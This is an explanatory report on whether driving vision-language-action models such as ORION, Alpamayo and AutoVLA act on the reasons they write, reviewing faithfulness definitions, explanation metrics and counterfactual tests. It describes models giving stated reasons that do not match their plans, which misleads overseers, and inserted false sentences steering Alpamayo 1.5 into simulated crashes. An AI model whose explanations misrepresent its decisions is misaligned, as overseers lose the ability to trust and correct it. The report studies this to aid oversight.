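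Hindsight can distort a summary as well. Alpamayo 2 Super can label recorded clips, and by default it has access to the path the car took next. Once the car has gone round the van, "it was waiting for a gap" is the natural explanation, even if the software spent most of the time classing the van as traffic. When a clip has no recorded future, NVIDIA shows developers how to have the model predict a path and use it in place of the observed one. The label then explains a movement that may never have happened. If the clip came from a car with different driving software, the label also explains decisions made by that software, not by the model.

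NVIDIA reports that these labels scored 0.652 for similarity to expert annotations on 8,000 clips, compared with 0.450 for Qwen3-VL 32B, a general-purpose model. It reports the same two scores for a question-answering test, so one pair may be a copying error. Either way, the similarity score measures agreement with experts who were also explaining the drive afterwards. A summary is safer for an overseer if each sentence has a timestamp and a link to the original trace and video.

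### Why matching a human's sentence proves little

Researchers often grade explanations by comparing them with one that a person wrote. BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, counts how many short runs of words in the generated sentence also appear in the human one. With runs of one to four words, and two sentences of equal length, it is

$$\text{BLEU} = (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4},$$

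where $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs that match. Suppose a person has written "the car is stopped because the van ahead is parked", and the model writes the same sentence with "queueing" as the last word. The shares are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and 6/7, which gives a score of 0.88 out of 1. The model has made the one mistake that could keep the car there for hours. If it writes "we wait behind a delivery vehicle whose driver has left", it is right but scores zero, because the sentences have no words in common.

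CIDEr, the overlap score from the Hint-AD tests, gives more weight to distinctive phrases, but much of the overlap in Kim and colleagues' data still comes from stock explanations. When two annotators described an action in identical words, their reasons for it scored 200.72 against each other. A reason taken from a different video with the same action still scored 136.72. A model could therefore get about two-thirds of the human score by learning the reasons people usually give for an action such as slowing down, without using any information about the road.

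Tang and colleagues point out that "trash bin" and "stalled car" have very different meanings, but a driving model should avoid both objects in the same way. The van is the reverse case, since "parked" and "queueing" have similar meanings but call for opposite actions.

A trained judge handles paraphrases better. LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, comes with Lingo-Judge, a model that checks whether an answer agrees with the human one. Alpamayo 2 Super scores 79.2 on it, Alpamayo 1.5 74.2 and GPT-4o 56.0. NVIDIA calibrated its AlpaJudge against human ratings. It grades whole traces, and one version needs no reference text. These judges would probably catch the difference between "parked" and "queueing", so a high score is reasonable evidence that a model understands the scene.

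As with GridDriver's reviewed explanations, matching the scene doesn't show why the car moved. When NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for better reasoning, the model's reasoning scores rose, but agreement between its stated reasoning and its path fell. General-purpose models can also take these tests without driving. On NVIDIA's benchmark for reasoning about unusual driving scenes, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Alpamayo 2 Super (0.502 to 0.433), even though it had no part in planning the trajectory.

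## What makes an explanation faithful, and how is that measured?

A good explanation of the scene and a true account of the decision need separate tests. Suppose a car approaches a crossing and its driving model writes "I am slowing for the pedestrian". That sentence can have four different properties:

- It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It can be plausible even if the crossing is empty, because cars often slow for pedestrians and a reader without the video has no reason to doubt it.
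- It is grounded if there really is a pedestrian. The pedestrian may be there while the planned trajectory keeps the car at a steady 40 km/h.
- It is consistent if the trajectory slows the car. The car may slow with a pedestrian in view, but because of a red light beyond the crossing.
- It is faithful if the pedestrian is what made the model slow the car.

A sentence can also be faithful without being grounded. If the model brakes because it has mistaken a postbox for a pedestrian, the sentence "braking for a pedestrian" correctly gives the model's reason, even though no pedestrian is there. An engineer would learn more from it than from a correct description of the scene that had nothing to do with the braking.

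The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough wouldn't need one. Comparing the explanation with a human-written answer doesn't help either, because that answer reflects what the model should have done.

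"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" rejects helpfulness as evidence that an explanation is faithful. It gives the invented example of a heatmap that highlights random words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this heatmap, although it never shows what the model used. Made-up reasons could likewise help a safety driver if they looked worse whenever the car was about to make a mistake.

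Papers also use "fidelity" in several senses. Jacovi and Goldberg use it for how often a simpler stand-in model, such as a decision tree, reproduces the original model's decisions. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) uses "causal fidelity" to mean something close to faithfulness. In this report, fidelity is only a measured score of how well an explanation predicts or reproduces a model's behaviour. A high score doesn't establish faithfulness. CW-Net, the planner with named concepts, scored well on this measure even though many of its concept labels were wrong.

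### Functional, behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Alpamayo-R1's reasoning is functional because training with reasoning traces improved its trajectories. Faithful reasoning can make driving worse if the model follows a mistaken trace.

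They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness by the evidence each requires. Researchers can assess behavioural faithfulness from recorded images, text and trajectories. To assess mechanistic faithfulness, they have to change a step in the reasoning and check whether the trajectory changes as a result.

The definition starts from a chain:

$$o \to z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3 \to a.$$

The observation $o$ contains the camera images and the car's own state. From it the model writes a scene description $z_1$, then a justification $z_2$, then a manoeuvre $z_3$ from a fixed list, such as "yield" and "lane keeping". The trajectory $a$ comes last, with 24 waypoints over six seconds. In a fully faithful model, each step depends only on the one before it:

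$$p(z_1,z_2,z_3,a \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)\,p(z_3 \mid z_2)\,p(a \mid z_3).$$

If an engineer changes "lane keeping" to "turn right" in the explanation, a mechanistically faithful model has to plan a right turn, even if everything in the images favours going straight. The images can influence the trajectory only through the explanation.

This is a very strict standard. The word "yield" doesn't specify how far away the pedestrian is, so a planner that received only the manoeuvre couldn't determine where to stop. Working models, including the one that Foutter and colleagues train, still have access to the images when they produce the trajectory, so they don't fully meet the definition. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this kind of difficulty, because any explanation simplifies the model and will therefore be wrong for some input. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation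 is, and for which tasks or inputs, than declare it faithful or unfaithful.

### The five checks

Interventions are hard to build into training, so Foutter and colleagues also define five checks that need only recorded outputs. Each check compares two parts of the chain.

| Parts compared | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Images and scene description | The description includes a pedestrian, but the crossing is empty |
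| Scene description and justification | The justification cites a pedestrian who is not in the description |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The justification is to let the pedestrian cross, but the manoeuvre is "pass" |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | The manoeuvre is "yield", but the car speeds up |
| Justification and trajectory | The justification is to stop completely, but the car only slows a little |

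The last check compares the justification directly with the trajectory, which catches mismatches the other checks miss. "Yield," for example, covers both slowing and stopping, so it fits both a justification for a complete stop and a trajectory that barely slows.

Let $R(u,v)$ be 1 if $v$ is consistent with $u$ and 0 if it isn't. A trace passes only if the product of all five is 1:

$$F = R(o,z_1)\,R(z_1,z_2)\,R(z_2,z_3)\,R(z_3,a)\,R(z_2,a).$$

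Foutter and colleagues sketch a proof that a mechanistically faithful model always passes, assuming a perfect judge:

1. For neighbouring parts of the chain, the model produces the later part from the earlier one alone. The later part's content must therefore come from the earlier one, and the judge finds them consistent.
2. The justification and the trajectory are not neighbours, but the only route between them runs through the manoeuvre. The trajectory's content can still be traced back to the justification.
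3. All five values are therefore 1, and so is their product.

One part can depend on another without following from it sensibly, so the first step assumes more than dependence. A model that accelerated whenever its justification contained the word "pedestrian" would base its action entirely on its words and still fail. The model that brakes for a postbox would fail the first check, although its explanation accurately describes its decision. The proof works for models that are faithful and also reason soundly at every step, so a failed check could point to an ordinary mistake instead of an unfaithful trace.

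Passing all five checks does not prove faithfulness either, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model plans its trajectory from the images alone, and separately writes an accurate description, a sensible justification and the right manoeuvre. It would pass every check, but deleting all of the text would leave the trajectory unchanged. The checks still help filter out bad traces, and Foutter and colleagues used them to train a critic.

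### Changing the words

Researchers can change a model's reasoning trace to test whether it affects the planned trajectory. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) turn this test into a formula in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. A model first writes its trace and plans a trajectory. The researchers then replace the trace and have the model plan again with the same images, route and record of the car's recent movement. They also reuse the random seed, because some planners start from random values and would otherwise produce a slightly different path each time.

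The raw effect of an edit $T$ is

$$d_T = \text{ADE}(a_T, a_{\text{self}}),$$

where $a_T$ is the trajectory planned with the edited text and $a_{\text{self}}$ the one planned with the model's own text. Average displacement error usually compares a plan with a human drive. Here it compares two plans from the same model, so it measures change, not error.

Some of that change may be a reaction to new wording and not to new meaning. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtract the change that a harmless paraphrase causes in the same scene:

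$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}}.$$

To compare models, they divide the average result by $C_{\text{cam}}$, the average change in the trajectory when they blank the model's cameras.

In this invented example, the car is driving straight ahead, and each trajectory has three points, given as metres from the starting position.

| Input | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Mean change (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
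| Own text: "Slow for the pedestrian" | 8.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | – |
| Paraphrase: "Reduce speed, someone is crossing" | 8.1 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 0.2 |
| Edit: "The road is clear, keep speed" | 8.3 | 15.0 | 19.7 | 1.0 |
| Own text, cameras blanked | 9.0 | 18.0 | 25.0 | 4.0 |

The edit moves the three points by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.7 metres, an average of 1.0 metre. Subtracting the 0.2 metres caused by the paraphrase leaves 0.8, and dividing by 4.0 gives 20%. The words have some effect, but they don't control the braking, since even with the false text the car covers 8.3 metres in the first second and 4.7 in the third.

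The effects of text and images don't have to add up to 100%, so the 20% is not the text's share of the decision. The score also doesn't show whether the edit made the planned distance longer or shorter. If the edited trajectory had been 7.7, 13.0 and 16.3 metres, the score would still be 20%, even though the car would have braked harder in response to text saying that the road was clear. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring the direction of the change in planned distance.

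### What each control rules out

Reinserting a model's own text, unchanged, could still move its trajectory if the software makes an error when converting the words back into tokens or rebuilding the results that the planner reads. Researchers therefore test this case separately. When Nguyen and colleagues did so, the trajectories of two Alpamayo models did not change, and those of ORION, another research VLA, moved by less than 2 millimetres. Larger changes in their other tests therefore came from the inserted text, not the procedure.

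Deleting the trace tests whether the model needs any text there, but it also makes the input shorter than the planner's usual input, which alone could change the plan. Manalu and colleagues therefore also replace the trace with filler, a string of full stops and line breaks with the same number of tokens. If filler changes the trajectory as much as a false reason does, the planner may depend on having ordinary text in that position rather than on what the text means.

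The researchers change the meaning of the stated decision in three ways. A language model rewrites it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", a fixed template negates it, or a decision sentence from another scene is inserted. A template can sound unnatural, and a sentence from another scene may refer to objects that aren't in this one, so a result is more convincing if all three edits have a similar effect. A second language model, from a different family, checks that the rewritten and negated versions state a different decision.

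Tang and colleagues recommend two tests. Removing a critical object from the trace should change the trajectory predictably, and editing irrelevant text should have no effect on it. A model that reacts strongly to every edit would fail the second test.

Song and colleagues trained separate driving models with and without written reasoning, and found only minor differences in their planning scores. This suggests that training on the reasoning added little. The comparison can't show whether a particular model's trajectory depends on the reasoning it has just written, because the models were trained differently. A direct test is to edit the reasoning of one fixed model and see whether its trajectory changes.

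### Changing the scene

Editing the explanation's text and checking whether the trajectory changes tests whether the words influenced the trajectory. But "I am slowing for the pedestrian" could be true even if the words had no influence, as when a separate model accurately explains the car's driving. To test the stated cause, evaluators need to remove the pedestrian from the scene and check whether the car still slows.

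Manalu and colleagues erase the object that the trace names from every camera frame, along with its shadow and reflections. They discard scenes where signs of the object remain, such as the red glow of a missing car's tail lights. The model then writes a new trace and plans a new trajectory from the edited images. If the trace named a pedestrian and the car slows exactly as before, the pedestrian was not necessary for the slowing. If both the trace and the trajectory change, the pedestrian mattered, but the edited images could have changed the trajectory directly or through the new trace. Distinguishing between these two routes also requires editing the text of the trace.

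### Language models as judges

Many of these tests rely on a language model to read the traces. For the five checks, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro and compared its judgments with those of four people on 100 traces. Excluding ties, the model agreed with the majority of people on 87% to 95% of traces, depending on the check. The people often disagreed with each other about whether a description matched the image, with an average Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.475, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

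The instructions to Gemini also differ from the chain in the proof. For the second check, Gemini must compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the scene description. A justification could therefore cite a pedestrian who appears in the image but not in the description and still pass.

Judges do better when the task is mostly reading. Nguyen and colleagues gave three language models the obstacle's true type and position, then had them vote on labels such as which action a trace states and whether it mentions the obstacle. The votes matched a person's labels almost perfectly on 200 traces. Comparing text with a trajectory is harder, because a path that bends left could be a lane change or a curve in the road. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), the strongest monitor gave the judge evidence about the car's position relative to its lane.

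Agreement between two judges is only limited evidence that their grades are right. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to grade the reasoning of 13 models, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.97. The judges evidently rank models similarly, but they could be making the same mistakes. Whether a judge tests faithfulness also depends on what it compares. The critic that helped to train *Alpamayo-R1* grades a reasoning trace against a reference trace, which doesn't test faithfulness.

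### Scoring against a recorded human drive

A trajectory close to a human driver's doesn't show that the model used its reasoning, or even its cameras. Song and colleagues trained one model only on text describing the car's current state, recent movement and route. Without seeing images or writing out reasoning, it matched or exceeded the planning scores of a model that did both.

Recorded drives also contain few of the situations that matter most. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) note that a moving car rarely has to brake for a stationary obstacle in its lane, because human drivers usually avoid that situation. They found 273 moments in recorded drives with a stationary object ahead, mostly vehicles parked at the kerb, and none required braking. Alpamayo 1.5 planned a path through the space occupied by the object in 2.5% of samples from these moments,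 compared with 58.1% in simulated scenes with an obstacle in the lane.

A recording also doesn't show what the driver would have done if the light had been red or the pedestrian absent. Chembu and colleagues had to generate reference trajectories for such cases with software and language models, then check them for collisions and for leaving the road. Intervention tests don't need a reference because they compare the model's trajectories before and after the intervention, but they can't show whether the new trajectory is better or worse.

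### Blanking the cameras as a yardstick

The percentage in an intervention test depends on how much the model uses its cameras. In the worked example, if blanking the cameras had moved the trajectory by 1 metre instead of 4, the text's 0.8-metre effect would have scored 80% rather than 20%. This is a concern for speed, because Cercola and colleagues found that removing the record of the car's recent movement changed Alpamayo 1.5's forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The cameras mattered much more for steering.

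The yardstick may also vary with the test. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, disturbed the images in several ways and found that the models' dependence on vision differed between single predictions and simulated driving. The effect in metres is therefore worth reading alongside the percentage.

### When changing the text changes nothing

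Suppose the edited trace describes a clear road, but the car still slows for the pedestrian. The planner may ignore text. It may normally use text but slow here because the image, which still shows the pedestrian, is enough evidence on its own. Or it may give less weight to text that conflicts with the image, which would be a useful safeguard against mistaken reasoning. The trajectory is the same in all three cases.

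Chembu and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a single scene, in which a car accelerates through a green light. They gave the driving model OpenREAD five contradictory traces, including one for braking at a red light and one for turning left. The model's trajectories barely differed when it had the camera images. They diverged when the researchers hid the images, and diverged further when the researchers also hid the car's recent movement. The text could influence the plan, but the images and movement data had overridden it.

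A positive result is also incomplete evidence. If a false trace changes the trajectory, the planner can respond to text, but the original, true trace may still have added no information beyond what was in the image.

One way to avoid the first problem is to choose scenes where the image gives no reason for the action in the text. Nguyen and colleagues inserted "stop for the pedestrian" while the car was driving along an empty simulated road, so any extra braking had to come from the text. They warn that because Alpamayo was trained on footage of real roads, it may interpret simulated images less well and rely on the text more than it would on a real street. They therefore treat the effect sizes they measured as an upper limit.

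## Do the stated reasons steer the car?

Between October 2025 and October 2026, several research groups changed what driving models write or see and measured the effect on their plans. In ORION and the models that Song and colleagues trained, the meaning of the text has almost no effect on the trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning, though less than to its camera input, so a false sentence can make it drive dangerously.

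### Training with and without reasons

To find out which inputs a planner needs, Song and colleagues built a dataset of about 50,000 real driving scenes. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each scene, using accurate data on the surroundings and the path the human driver took next. It had to explain that path without revealing that it knew the future. The researchers then trained several versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out different parts each time.

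The table gives nuPlan scores for three-second plans, with higher scores being better. The open-loop score compares a plan with the recorded drive. For the closed-loop score, a simulated car follows its own plans while other road users repeat their recorded movements. "Text about the car" means its current state, recent movement and route.

| Writes reasoning | Sees images | Text about the car | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
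|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No | Yes | All | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No | No | All | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Yes | Yes | No recent movement | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Yes | Yes | None | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the reasoning made no real difference to the scores, even when the images were left out too. Without the text about the car, the scores collapsed. Song and colleagues propose that, under current training methods, models learn to extend the car's recent movement into the future, and that their written reasoning is a by-product with no causal effect on the plan. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

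These models differ in their training, so Song and colleagues also ran a test within a single model. They replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible decision from another scene, then let it plan. Its open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39.

A model that obeyed the text would have scored much worse, so the text clearly didn't control the car's path. But the test could easily miss a smaller influence. The model scored 92.36 when its images were replaced with ones from a contradictory scene, which suggests that almost any plan that continues the car's recent movement scores well over three seconds. The score also doesn't show how far individual paths shifted.

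The attention weights are less convincing. In the last layer, the planning step gave 27.0% of its attention to the text about the car, 19.4% to the reasoning and 1.8% to the images. In the middle layer, however, the reasoning received more attention than the text about the car (21.1% to 17.9%). Attention is also an unreliable guide to influence, as the tests on PlanT 2.0 showed.

Song and colleagues found stronger evidence by giving the model a false history. They left the images unchanged but mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement, so that a drift from the left became a drift from the right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides, but in every sample they inspected, the model still wrote correct reasons for the original direction. An overseer reading those reasons would have expected a left turn when the car was about to turn right.

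Adding a false sideways speed of 10% of the car's forward speed moved the end of the planned path by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried it. GPT-4o, which was not trained for this task, also overreacted, by 2.55 metres. The hypothesis therefore fits more than one model, but all the models tested receive the car's movement as text, which makes the shortcut easy to learn. Song and colleagues trained no model much larger than 7 billion parameters.

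### ORION's words match its actions but do not cause them

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested three published models in CARLA, a driving simulator. They first checked whether each model's text agreed with the speed it output for the car. If the text called for braking, for example, the speed should have been lower. ORION did well, with text and speed agreeing in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. Agreement for Alpamayo 1.5 ranged from 100% down to 13%, and was lowest at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car.

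Part of Alpamayo's poor result comes from timing. The car slowed early and was already crawling while the stated action was still to brake. Someone comparing the two would mark this as a contradiction, although the car had carried out the stated action.

The researchers then took a passage that ORION had written just before braking and substituted it for the model's text at every step of a drive along an empty street. This shortened the distance that the model planned to cover in three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The change does not show that the model followed the text, because the passage mentions a stationary car far ahead but ends by advising the model to maintain speed and follow the lane.

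Shuffling the words into a random order shortened the distance by 0.429 metres, practically the same amount as the original text. The researchers noticed that "depicts" appeared in every text on this route, so they replaced the whole passage with that word, repeated to the same length. This shortened the distance by 0.846 metres, almost twice as much as the original.

Longer strings of "depicts" generally had a stronger effect. In a further set of runs, three repetitions lengthened the planned distance by 0.23 metres and 150 shortened it by 3.7 metres. Sensible text often did the opposite of what it said:

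| Inserted text | Average speed in the simulated drive (m/s) |
|---|---|
| ORION's own text | 6.45 |
| Stop for a pedestrian | 8.17 |
| Stop for a red light | 8.18 |
| Accelerate | 6.35 |
| "Depicts" 150 times | 3.53 |

ORION's text therefore affects its driving, but not through its meaning. The words and actions usually agree because the model derives both from the same images. An overseer who watched ORION for an hour and saw the text match the speed nearly every time would reasonably but mistakenly trust the text.

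The text was also often wrong about the scene. When a pedestrian stood or walked in the lane, ORION's text described nonexistent things in 50% to 72% of cases, compared with 17% to 19% for Alpamayo 1.5.

### Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning

On the same kind of empty street, Nguyen and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 three pieces of text, and each changed the distance it planned to cover in two seconds in the direction the words implied. A false report of a stationary car blocking the lane shortened that distance by 0.39 metres, a false report of a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and advice to accelerate on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres.

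These shifts are small for a car that can travel up to 17 metres in two seconds in this simulator. But they accumulate when the car acts on its plans, because each new plan starts from a slightly lower speed and the researchers inserted the false sentence again at every step. After 5.9 seconds, the car with the false report had travelled 20.1 metres less than it would have without it, about a third of the route. With the false pedestrian, the shortfall was 14.9 metres. The text about a clear road made no discernible difference over the same time.

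A true statement could also improve the driving. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5's text described obstacles that weren't there, such as speed bumps and animals, and the car got stuck and failed to finish in all four trials. When the researchers replaced the text with a statement that the road was clear, the car finished every time. This is good evidence that the model's text had been keeping the car from finishing.

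Its predecessor, Alpamayo-R1, responded in the right directions but much more weakly. None of the inserted sentences changed its planned distance by more than 0.07 metres.

### Editing the reasons on real footage

Manalu and colleagues tested four models on recorded drives: ORION, both Alpamayo models and AutoVLA, which writes its reasoning and then its path as a single sequence of tokens. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's own dataset. The table shows how much farther each edit moved the path than a paraphrase did, as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras, calculated from the distances they report.

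| Model and footage | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

Deleting the text or replacing it with filler affects ORION and AutoVLA more than changing the decision it states. Both models seem to need ordinary text in that position, whatever it means. For ORION, this agrees with the result of the simulator test that shuffled the words. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both sets of footage, so the choice of scenes probably doesn't explain it.

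Of the four, only Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. Rewriting the decision moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres and the endpoint by 2.09 metres. Alpamayo-R1 responded to rewriting but hardly at all to the other two edits, so it is less certain that its response depended on meaning.

The zero for Alpamayo 1.5 means that deleting its text moved the path about as much as paraphrasing it. In these scenes, the model apparently plans much the same path with or without its written reasons, even though a false reason can change the path. Its own text may mostly repeat what the planner already gets from the images. If so, a remote operator could read an accurate reason for waiting behind the van even though the car would have waited without generating that reason.

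Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and action is weak. That seems right for ORION and AutoVLA, but for Alpamayo 1.5 it depends on what one expects. Editing one sentence of its reasoning had a fifth of the effect of blanking every camera. That is not negligible, since blanking every camera is a drastic change and the images in these tests still showed the original reason for the manoeuvre.

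### Removing the object that the text names

The same researchers prepared 157 object-removal cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. None of the new texts treated the missing object as present. This is encouraging, because a model that merely recited common reasons for its manoeuvre might have kept mentioning a truck that was no longer there.

The path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path barely changed. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspection and don't report how common they are.

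### Does 71 out of 155 mean that the words are wrong?

Manalu and colleagues took the unedited scenes in which the text said the car would go left or right and checked whether its path ended on that side. For Alpamayo 1.5, the path matched the text in only 71 of 155 scenes. Alpamayo-R1 matched in 59 of 121, while AutoVLA matched in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM and 66 of 74 from NVIDIA's dataset.

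The test uses only the sideways position of the path's last point. On a curved road, that position depends on the bend as well as the manoeuvre. For a gentle curve of radius $R$, a car that stays in its lane for a distance $s$ ends up off its original straight line by roughly

$$y \approx \frac{s^2}{2R}.$$

Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead, which is about 89 metres at 50 km/h. Over that distance, a bend with a radius of one kilometre, barely noticeable to a driver, would take the car almost 4 metres to one side of a straight path. A nudge round a parked vehicle might shift it by only a metre. So a car that nudges right on a road bending gently left would still finish on the left, and the test would record a contradiction. The car may also have passed the obstacle and returned to the middle of its lane before the 6.4 seconds are up.

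This is an inference from the method, not something that Manalu and colleagues report. Bends unrelated to the manoeuvre would produce matches about half the time, which is consistent with the two Alpamayo models' match rates of 46% and 49%. But words unrelated to the path would give the same result. Measuring the path relative to the lane could separate the two explanations. Until someone does that for these scenes, Alpamayo 1.5's 71 matches in 155 scenes are weak evidence that its stated reasons differ from its driving.

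AutoVLA's high score needs similar care. On DriveLM, its "left" and "right" paths ended a median of 7 metres apart, which suggests turns or lane changes that are easy to detect from the endpoints. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which both its text and its path could be following. Changing the stated decision hardly moved the path, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Disturbing the images

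Two smaller studies look at whether text and path change together, without editing the text. The first, *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), added noise, fog, darkness or glare to images from 1,996 scenes and ran Alpamayo-R1 on both the clean and the disturbed versions. The path changed by an average of 4.1 metres when the text stayed exactly the same, and 21.8 metres when even one word changed.

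Those distances appear to be the square root of the summed squared differences at all 64 waypoints. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ gives a typical difference of about 0.5 metres per waypoint when the text stayed the same and 2.7 metres when it changed. The model's average errors support this reading, since its paths were only 2.0 to 2.3 metres from the recorded drive and two of them could hardly be 21.8 metres apart at every point. The 5-metre threshold that Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe as enough for a car to leave several lanes would then be about 0.6 metres per waypoint.

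The fivefold ratio holds either way, but it doesn't show that the text changed the path. Fog could have disturbed an earlier stage that both depend on, as the researchers acknowledge. Darkness changed 39% of the texts but raised the average path error by only 0.05 metres. Checking for changed text caught 65% of the paths that exceeded the 5-metre threshold, but the check needs the text for a clean image, which a car in fog would not have.

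Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that Alpamayo-R1's average error was 11.8% lower when it wrote its reasons. This gain shows that the reasoning is useful but not that it is faithful, a distinction Foutter and colleagues make. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suppressed the text by limiting the model's output to a single token, which changed both the length and the content of the planner's input. In the edits on real footage, filler of the right length barely changed Alpamayo-R1's path, so some of the gain may come from having tokens in that position rather than from their content.

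The other study, *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026), compares the text with the scene and the car's path in 300 outputs from Alpamayo-R1 across 100 scenes. The reasoning matched the scene in 42.5% of cases, and agreement between reasoning and action averaged 48.3%. The car continued in 37.9% of the cases where the stated action was to stop.

Agreement between a model's text and its actions is a poor measure of whether the text influences the actions. In CARLA tests, ORION's text agreed with its actions but didn't cause them, while Alpamayo 1.5's text did affect its actions even though the model often scored badly on agreement. An operator who read "stop" and saw the car keep going would still be right to worry.

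### A conflicting result for Alpamayo 1.5

Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 the same five contradictory traces in the green-light scene they had used for OpenREAD. Its path was the same with every trace, even without the camera images and the record of the car's recent movement, when OpenREAD's paths had spread out. They describe Alpamayo's reasoning as decorative with respect to its actions.

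This is hard to reconcile with the other experiments on the same model. If the planner could respond to text at all, it should have done so here, where it had lost its images and its history. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the inserted traces never reached the planner. Nguyen and colleagues ran a check in which they reinserted the model's own text. Chembu and colleagues report no such check, and they judged the paths by eye. One scene without such a check should count for much less than hundreds of scenes with one.

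In a larger part of the same benchmark, 13 models had to plan for a changed scene described in words, such as the same junction with a red light. ORION's path was nearly identical to its original in 98.7% of cases, SimLingo's in 80.4% and Alpamayo 1.5's in 34.0%. Alpamayo's path changed meaningfully in the right direction in only 16.8% of cases, and the best model, WiseAD, reached 48.7%.

These were instructions to imagine something that the images contradicted. A car that ignores a description of a red light when its cameras show a green one is arguably behaving well, so the result is little evidence about a model's own reasoning. But it does limit what an engineer can learn by asking a model "what would you do if the light were red?" and reading the path it returns.

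Across the 13 models, accuracy on questions about causes in the scene was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the planned path ($r = -0.1$). Explaining traffic and driving through it seem to be largely separate skills in these models.

### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from testing in the CARLA simulator. ORION was trained on CARLA data, so it is suited to the simulator, while the Alpamayo models probably rely more on text there than they would on real roads. But Alpamayo 1.5 also responded to the meaning of the text on real footage from NVIDIA's own dataset, so the simulator did not create the effect, though it may exaggerate it.

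A model's architecture affects whether its stated reasoning can influence its path. Alpamayo's action expert can access the stored results for every token of the reasoning trace. ORION compresses its images and text into a single planning token before it generates a path, and the meaning may be lost in that step. But access to the text is evidently not enough, because AutoVLA generates its path directly after its reasoning, with every word available, and the path still depends little on the stated decision.

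Training seems to matter more. The two Alpamayo models share a design, but only the newer one responds consistently to meaning. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released version of Alpamayo-R1 had learned only from examples, while Alpamayo 1.5 also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and is trained to favour those that earn a high reward. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to this stage, which rewarded agreement between text and path. They also note that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

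The studies also measure the size of an effect in different ways. For Alpamayo 1.5, a false sentence can shorten a single two-second plan by 0.39 metres, shift a 6.4-second plan by a fifth as much as blanking the cameras does, or reduce the distance travelled by 20.1 metres when someone repeats it for six seconds. These figures are compatible, but an engineer checking one plan might dismiss the effect, while a remote operator would see a car that had almost stopped on an empty road.

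### Text that steers the car can also mislead it

Alpamayo 1.5's response to the meaning of the text looks like good news for anyone supervising it, because the text is at least connected to the driving. Nguyen and colleagues then tested what happens when the text is wrong and there is a real obstacle in the road. At every step, they inserted a sentence advising the car to accelerate because the road ahead was clear. Without that sentence, the car stopped for the obstacle every time.

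| Obstacle | Trials in which the false text caused a crash |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

Their explanation is that text can override the images when an obstacle takes up little of the view, but not when it takes up most of it. Four trials for each obstacle are too few to locate this boundary, and it would probably shift in the car's favour with real images. The pattern is still worrying because small or partly hidden hazards are also the ones a model is most likely to leave out of its own description.

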